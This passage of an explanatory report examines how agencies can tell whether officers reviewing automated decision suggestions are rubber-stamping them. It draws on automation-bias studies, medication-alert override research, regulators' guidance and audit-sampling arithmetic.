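Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people can open the information that shows an aid is wrong and still follow it. Their first experiment had 42 participants with an aid and 14 without. Those with an aid opened 93.5% of the readings strictly necessary to verify its correct diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it, while only one of the 14 unaided participants misdiagnosed the same fault. Of the 18, 11 had opened every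 reading they needed to see that the aid was mistaken, so an auditor who relied on a log of opened readings would have wrongly concluded that they had checked the diagnosis properly.

Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual. The two groups had spent similar amounts of time on the earlier faults, so nobody could have used their normal pace to identify those who would miss the error. This suggests that a benefits office could compare the time an officer spends on files that contradict the suggestion with the time she spends on files that support it. The agency would first have to find out which files contradict it.

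Manzey and colleagues suspected that some participants had looked at the readings without taking them in. In a second experiment, with 88 students, they stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings she had opened and what they showed. The results suggest that people follow wrong advice because they check too little, look without noticing the contradiction, or notice it and trust the aid anyway. Just after an officer signs, an agency could ask her what income the payslip showed. If she opened the payslip but can't answer, she may not have read it.

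Measured complacency also depends on which readings are counted as required checks. In the first experiment, participants gradually opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, while still opening nearly all of the necessary ones. Counting every useful reading would have suggested growing complacency, but Manzey and colleagues interpreted the change as people learning to check efficiently.

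Participants also checked less when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Participants whose aid would carry out the repair itself skipped these interventions most often. Benefits officers might similarly open the payslips but not phone the employer. The group whose aid would carry out the repair also took the least time to verify diagnoses, yet 36% of its members followed the wrong one, compared with 43% and 50% in the other two groups. The difference was not significant, but it doesn't suggest that the fastest group was the most easily misled.

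These were students doing an unfamiliar task, but the research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency also affects experts and occurs when other tasks compete for their attention. The bigger obstacle for an agency is deciding what belongs on the list. The documents needed to verify a claimant's income are fairly clear, but there is no such list for disputed questions, such as whether two flatmates are a couple.

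### Judging overrides on their merits

An override shows that an officer did not copy the suggestion, which seems to make it more direct evidence of review, but an override can be as automatic as an acceptance. Hospitals have long seen this with medication alerts, which warn a physician that an order may be unsafe because of the dose, an allergy or the patient's kidney function. A physician who overrides the alert keeps the order, which was their initial judgment. Physicians who see too many irrelevant alerts may start dismissing them unread, a problem known as alert fatigue.

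*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that physicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Experts who examined the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. A hospital's override rate therefore doesn't show what share of its overrides were appropriate. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of drugs that can harm the kidneys, prescribers overrode 78.2% of kidney-related alerts, and reviewers considered 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate.

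*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reported a higher override rate but much better decisions. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records for 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department, including those that physicians had followed. Physicians had overridden 92.9% of the alerts, and the panel judged 92.4% of all responses appropriate.

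| | Physician followed the alert | Physician overrode it | Panel couldn't judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 13 (appropriate) | 15 (inappropriate) | 0 |
| Alert not relevant | 8 (inappropriate) | 340 (appropriate) | 6 |

Almost all of the overrides were justified because only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant. But physicians overrode 15 of those 28, more than half. An audit of overrides alone would have found 340 of 355 appropriate, or 96%. It would have missed the eight cases in which physicians were wrong to follow an alert, out of the 21 they followed. The numbers are small, but in this sample acceptances were wrong more often than overrides.

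The panel also found that the hospital's computer logs were unreliable. The logs classified 200 alerts as overridden and 182 as not overridden. Since the panel counted 355 overrides, at least 155 of the 182 must have been overrides too. Many physicians withdrew an order after the alert and entered it again within 48 hours. A benefits system could make a similar mistake if an officer accepted a suggested refusal and reopened the claim the next day to grant it.

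Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that physicians frequently overrode, so 92.9% is not the rate for the whole hospital. The panel members often disagreed before settling each case by discussion. Kappa was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the response was appropriate, compared with 0.79 to 0.97 in the systematic review. The uneven mix of cases may partly explain the low values, but a different panel could still change the counts of 15 and eight inappropriate responses.

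Even a legally required override log is informative only after someone has judged a sample of both overrides and acceptances. In the three benefits offices, overrides are much easier to audit than acceptances. Offices A and C have 62 overrides each, few enough to examine in full, and an auditor would find 48 correct in Office A and 19 in Office C. These two offices also have 938 acceptances each, of which 52 are wrong in Office A and 81 in Office C. In a random sample of 200 acceptances from each office, the auditor would expect to find about 11 wrong in Office A and 17 in Office C, a difference small enough to arise by chance.

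## Indicators an agency could track

Regulators already ask organisations to log overrides. An agency that wants to detect rubber-stamping has to decide what else to collect, how often to collect it, and which results should prompt a closer look.

### What oversight bodies ask for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An agency can't avoid this restriction just by having someone sign the decision. A government text published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025) describes a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on Schufa, a German credit agency. The court held that if the outcome of an application depends mainly on an automatically generated probability score, the decision counts as automated even though a person makes it. Excessive reliance can therefore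 change a decision's legal status as well as its quality.

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. The reviewer should do this for every decision, and the organisation should record the reviewer's part in it. The ICO adds that ad hoc spot checks aren't sufficient, because they leave some decisions unchecked. An agency can use audit samples to measure how well its officers review cases, but not to replace that review.

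The consultation on this draft ran until 29 May 2026, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the final version that summer. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

None of the draft's criteria is numerical. The ICO came closer to a numerical criterion in 2019, when it said that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs (quoted in Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). Office A's reviewers agree with the system 93.8% of the time, but they would pass this test if their files showed how they reached their decisions.

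The ICO's audit toolkit is more specific. In *Human review*, the ICO expects a log of overrides with the reasons for them, a manageable caseload, and reviewers who are independent and can influence senior decisions. It also expects a written test plan that specifies the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerated error. The organisation chooses the numbers. The tolerance applies to errors in the system's output, so an office could stay within it without measuring how many of those errors its reviewers accept.

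In the consultation draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), proposes tracking how often staff reject the algorithm's outcome, as a starting point for further investigation. It also proposes counting complaints, objections and requests for human intervention, and testing staff with deliberately misleading outputs. The draft includes questions about how long officers have for each decision and how many they make a day, but AP considers no single amount of time ideal. The final guidance appeared on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

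Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it does not set an override rate or a sample size. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the American standards institute, recommends that organisations define, assess and document human oversight, but it does not set a figure either.

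The ICO's toolkit and the AP's draft name quantities an agency can measure, but neither sets a level that counts as too high or too low. That is probably wise, because a single threshold for agreement would treat Offices A and C alike.

### What agencies disclose

UK central government departments and their arm's-length bodies must publish details, in a public register, of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that the register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, including tools for Universal Credit risk scoring and child maintenance compliance. A claimant can use the register to find out that a tool exists, but to judge how officers use it, she would also need to know how often they change or reject its output and how often they are right to do so.

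The ICO also cites a government survey of organisations that have adopted AI, in which 84% said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and Office B could truthfully say that a person checks every suggestion even if its reviewers only glance at each one before accepting it.

Other published figures describe benefits rather than errors. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that its algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. That estimate can't show how many honest claimants the algorithms flag, or how many of them an officer clears before their payments stop.

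Benefits agencies can publish error rates. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) cites US Department of Agriculture data on SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Nearly half of SNAP denials in 2022 resulted from an incorrect decision by a person or lacked proper notice. Because the figure includes faulty notices, the share of people wrongly denied food assistance was probably lower, but publishing it still lets the public see that something is going badly wrong.

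An agency that uses drafted decisions could publish something similar. Office A might report that its reviewers accepted 938 of 1,000 suggestions, that officers who hadn't seen the suggestions agreed with about 80% of them, and that reviewers accepted an estimated 52 of 100 wrong ones. For letters, it could report how many drafts contained a factual error and how many of those errors reached claimants, which would reveal much more than an average edit rate.

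### Sampling in American benefits adjudication

American agencies have experience measuring decision quality outside the context of AI. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) describes this experience in a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. For over 15 years, the Board of Veterans Appeals reviewed a random 5% of its original decisions. The Social Security Administration (SSA) has sampled decisions since the mid-1970s.

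A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but may contain few cases of the kind that causes trouble. Ho and colleagues therefore also recommend stratified sampling, which deliberately draws more cases from certain groups. The agency must then weight the results. Suppose 200 of an office's 1,000 claims come from self-employed people, and auditors check 100 of these and 100 of the other 800. They find 26 wrong suggestions among the self-employed and 6 among the rest. Adding these up gives 32 in 200, or 16%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the caseload gives (200 × 26% + 800 × 6%) ÷ 1,000, or 10%.

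Appeals are a poor substitute for sampling. Few people appeal against a wrong grant, and many who are wrongly refused lack the money or help to appeal. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which errors were about as common in cases that nobody appealed as in all cases. Agencies may also learn little from the appeals they lose. By the early 2000s, the SSA had found that the reasons for sending decisions back to judges stayed largely the same, and that sending them back had not significantly changed the judges' behaviour. Ho and colleagues still think appeals can help to spot an issue or type of case that produces an unusual number of reversals.

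American judges also worked with drafted decisions long before language models. At the SSA, support staff may write the first draft of a judge's decision. The judge is supposed to catch any errors before signing, but Ho and colleagues point out that caseload pressure can weaken this check. They recommend evaluating the support staff's work as well, to find out where errors arise. An agency that uses machine drafts should likewise store and assess each draft separately from the signed version. Otherwise it can't tell a good draft from a bad one that an officer repaired.

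For automated systems, Martin and colleagues propose a method called "human alongside the loop", in which an agency regularly checks a random sample of outputs. This measures the system's accuracy, and an agency that adds the signed decisions can measure its reviewers' accuracy too. The checks also help staff keep the expertise to do the work themselves. Martin and colleagues warn that applying the same safeguards to every use of AI would burden agencies that are already slow and error-prone. A monthly blind review would make little sense for software that only checks whether a form is blank.

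### A tiered set of indicators

An agency can collect routine logs for every case, but it can use them only to identify possible problems. In a monthly blind review, second officers decide a random sample of files without seeing the suggestions. The agency can then estimate how often officers and the system agree independently and, with some outside evidence, how accurate the system is. It can also measure how many errors reviewers let through by checking their decisions on wrong suggestions that auditors found or that the agency planted in test files.

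No regulator prescribes the readings in this table. They follow from what each measure can and can't establish.

| Indicator and formula | Data needed | How often | Reading that should prompt an inquiry | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate = decisions that match the suggestion ÷ all decisions | Routine log: suggestions and signed decisions | Monthly | Above the plausible range for the system's accuracy, or a sharp change from the office's own past | Easier cases, or a better system |
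| Very short reviews = decisions signed before the file could load ÷ all decisions | Routine log: time stamps and loading times | Weekly | Any cluster | The officer read the file in an earlier session |
| Evidence opened = necessary documents opened ÷ all necessary documents | Routine log, with a list of documents for each type of claim | Monthly | A fall while the mix of claims stays the same | The list includes documents that these claims don't need |
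| Drafts without substantive edits = drafts with no change to a fact or outcome ÷ all drafts | Routine log: drafts and final texts, with edits sorted by type | Quarterly | A rise while drafts contain as many errors as before | Simpler letters with less to correct |
| Time available = officers' working minutes ÷ cases | Routine log: rosters and caseloads | Monthly | Less time than blind reviewers need | Blind reviewers take longer because they start from nothing |
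| Agreement gap = agreement rate − share of blind decisions that match the suggestion | Blind review of about 200 cases | Monthly | A growing gap without a gain in accuracy | The second officers are less experienced |
| System accuracy = right suggestions ÷ all suggestions in the sample | Blind review, plus outside evidence | Monthly | Clearly below the agreement rate | Auditors used evidence that arrived after the decision |
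| Agreement when wrong = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions | Errors from audits, system faults or test files | Once about 90 errors have accumulated | Clearly above the share of the same errors that blind reviewers also make | Nobody could have seen the errors in the file |
| Rejection when right = right suggestions overridden ÷ all right suggestions | Audit of overrides, plus the estimate of system accuracy | Quarterly | Wrong overrides outnumber right ones | One disputed rule accounts for most of them |

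Suppose Offices A and C each decide 1,000 cases in a month. According to their logs, officers in both offices agree with the suggestion in 93.8% of cases. In each office, second officers decide 200 files without seeing the suggestions and match them in 160, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 85%. The gap of about 14 points is too large to be chance, so the suggestions are probably changing decisions. Auditors then establish that 180 of the 200 suggestions were right, which puts the system's accuracy between 85% and 93%. The agreement rate is just above that range, so both offices are probably accepting more than a few errors, which are worth identifying.

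The auditors have to check some cases where the second officer and the system agree. In the three offices, both are wrong in 4% of cases, or about eight of the 200. An agency that assumed they were right whenever they agreed would count 188 correct suggestions instead of 180 and estimate the system's accuracy at 94%. Agreement would then seem lower than the system's accuracy, and nobody would investigate. Comparing a sample of agreed cases with tax records or employers' data could reveal errors that both made.

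Ho and colleagues warn that, under a very strict standard of review, auditors may substitute their own judgment for an adjudicator's where reasonable people could differ. They also want auditors to have experience of the work, the respect of their peers, and enough independence to criticise a decision. An officer who audits her own manager may not feel free to criticise the manager's decisions.

A reading that prompts an inquiry may point to a management problem. If second officers need a median of 12 minutes per file but the office schedules each of them for 60 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, they have only 7.5 minutes per file. The agency should then reduce the caseload before it questions anyone's diligence. In 2013, the SSA limited its judges to 960 decisions a year as part of its efforts to improve quality.

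### How many cases an audit needs

Estimating how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions takes far more cases than estimating how often they agree with suggestions overall, because only cases with wrong suggestions can be used. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, 200 audited cases contain about 20 wrong ones. If reviewers accepted 12 of these, the estimated rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. An agency could not tell from this sample whether its reviewers catch most wrong suggestions or miss about three quarters of them.

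The margin of error for a share *p*, based on *n* wrong suggestions, is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a margin of ten percentage points around 60%, *n* must be 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1², or about 92 wrong suggestions. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the agency would have to audit about 920 cases to find that many. The number of cases rises steeply if the system is more accurate or the agency wants a narrower margin.

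| System accuracy | Cases for a margin of 10 points | Cases for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 920 | 3,690 |
| 95% | 1,840 | 7,380 |
| 99% | 9,200 | 36,900 |

An office that audits 200 cases a month would take about five months to reach 920. One that decides 1,000 cases a month and audits 5% of them, as the Board of Veterans Appeals did, would take about a year and a half. If the supplier changed the system during that time, the result would mix errors from two versions and might not be accurate for either. With a very accurate system, test files are probably the only practical way to collect enough wrong suggestions.

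The margin of error depends on how many cases the agency audits and very little on their share of the caseload. To audit 200 cases, an office with 1,000 cases would have to review 20% of them, while an office with 10,000 would have to review only 2%. Small offices that use the same system could each audit fewer cases by combining their samples, though this would hide differences between them.

An agency can also save work by auditing all 62 overrides but only a random 200 of the 938 acceptances. In Office A, 11 wrong suggestions among the 200 imply about 52 among all 938. Reviewers caught another 48, so agreement when wrong is 52 ÷ (52 + 48), or 52%.

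| | Office A | Office C |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions among the 62 overrides | 48 | 19 |
| Wrong suggestions in a sample of 200 acceptances | 11 | 17 |
| Estimated wrong suggestions among all 938 acceptances | 52 | 80 |
| Agreement when wrong | 52% | 81% |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | 38% to 65% | 73% to 87% |

The overrides and these small samples of acceptances, 262 audited cases in each office, are enough to distinguish the offices clearly. But each error in the sample of acceptances represents nearly five in the caseload, so a few mistakes by the auditors would distort the result. The agency should mix the overrides and acceptances together and hide which is which, to keep the auditors from guessing the expected answer.

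### Judging individual officers

An audit large enough to describe an office provides very little information about any one officer. If ten officers share Office A's work equally, a 200-case audit covers 20 cases from each, about two of which have wrong suggestions. To measure one officer's rate to within ten points, auditors would need to check about 920 of her decisions, which is almost a full year's work at the SSA's limit of 960 a year. By the time they finished, her caseload, her job or the version of the system she uses might have changed.

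A 5% sample of 960 decisions is 48 cases, of which about five have wrong suggestions. Suppose an agency has 40 officers who are all equally careful and accept 52% of wrong suggestions in the long run. The chance that any one officer accepts all five is 0.52⁵, or 3.8%, so one or two of the 40 will probably do so. About one will reject all five. In a league table, these officers would appear to differ greatly in how carefully they check suggestions, but the difference would be due to chance.

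The SSA's Appeals Council doesn't select cases based on who decided them or in which office. An agency that uses its audits to improve training, forms or the system can select cases the same way, because it doesn't need a score for each officer.

Some evidence justifies looking at one person's work. An officer who repeatedly signs before the file could have loaded should have to explain how she reviewed it. The same applies to an officer who accepts all 12 wrong suggestions in a year's test files, since someone who accepts 52% of wrong suggestions in the long run would accept all 12 only about once in 2,600 times. Even then, the agency should first read the files and talk to her, because the errors may all have concerned a rule on which she received bad instructions.

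### Errors that harm and errors that favour the claimant

Combining wrong refusals with wrong grants can hide a serious problem. Suppose 60 of Office A's 100 wrong suggestions were to refuse a valid claim and 40 were to grant an invalid one. Its reviewers accept 30 of the wrong refusals and 22 of the wrong grants. In a second office with the same mix of wrong suggestions, reviewers accept 48 of the wrong refusals and 4 of the wrong grants, so 18 more families go without money they are entitled to. Agreement when wrong is 52% in both offices, but in the second office it is 80% for wrong refusals and 10% for wrong grants. Reviewers there seem to examine suggestions to pay more carefully than suggestions not to pay, most of which they approve.

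Such a pattern could develop without bad intentions, for example if managers ask about every large payment but never about a refusal. The AP's consultation draft gives a related example of an insurance intermediary that instructs staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Quality control can have the same effect. In 1984, a federal court criticised an SSA review programme for an "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates". Ho and colleagues read the ruling as suggesting that the agency was using the programme to grant fewer claims, not necessarily to improve its decisions.

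An agency should therefore report agreement when wrong separately for suggestions to grant and suggestions to refuse. This requires larger samples. If 6% of all suggestions are wrong refusals and 4% are wrong grants, finding 92 wrong refusals takes a random sample of about 1,530 cases, and finding 92 wrong grants takes about 2,300. Auditors who can't check that many should probably prioritize refusals, because a wrongly refused family may be unable to pay its rent. They should still check some grants, since claimants rarely appeal against them.

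A wrong grant can also hurt the claimant later, if the agency demands the money back after she has spent it. Accusations of fraud can do even more damage. Martin and colleagues describe an automated system in Michigan that falsely accused thousands of people receiving unemployment benefits. Some lost their benefits and reported facing fines of up to $100,000.

The agency should also check whether errors fall more heavily on some groups of claimants. In its advice on automated risk selection, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) requires organisations to examine the risk of discrimination in advance and reassess it periodically. Samples for small groups will often be too small to rule out a difference, so finding no statistically significant difference is little reassurance.

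### Gaming and side effects

Officers who know what managers count may change their behaviour to improve the count. An override quota is especially harmful. Suppose a manager in Office A demands that officers override 10% of suggestions instead of 6.2%, or 38 more per 1,000 cases. If they choose these at random from the 938 suggestions they would have accepted, they will correct about two wrong decisions and spoil about 36 right ones. The office's total will fall from 934 right decisions to about 900, no better than the system alone, although its higher override rate will make it look more careful.

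Reviewers would probably choose the overrides that cause them the least trouble. They might turn refusals into grants because nobody appeals against a grant, or grants into refusals if managers mostly worry about spending. Where a decision includes an amount or a date, they could change it slightly and record an override without reconsidering the claim.

An officer can improve her other figures just as easily by making token edits and leaving files open on screen. She could also open every document in a separate tab within a few seconds and read none of them, and the log would show perfect use of evidence. The simplest remedy is not to tie targets or bonuses to these figures, so that officers have little reason to manipulate them.

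An agency with a target for fewer appeal reversals benefits when claimants don't appeal, whatever the reason. It could meet the target by making better decisions, but also by writing refusal letters that people can't understand or hiding the appeal instructions on the last page. A fall in reversals is encouraging only if blind review also finds fewer wrong refusals.

Sampling can also divert attention. Ho and colleagues warn that adjudicators may concentrate on the types of case they expect auditors to select and neglect the rest. Choosing cases at random after the officer has signed makes this harder to do.

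Monitoring can cause the rubber-stamping it is meant to detect. When Poland introduced its profiling system for unemployed people, employees received a handbook explaining that the system recorded every change they made. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. According to the AP, staff rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment. Their low override rate would therefore not have measured how often they thought the algorithm was wrong.

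An override log can create a milder form of the same pressure. If an officer has to write a reason for every override but can accept a suggestion with one click, accepting is quicker and less likely to attract questions. Asking for a sentence about the evidence in both cases would remove that difference, but officers would write a lot of stock phrases. An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random share of all decisions, and tell the officer only after she has made her choice. She would then be as likely to have to explain accepting a suggestion as rejecting one.
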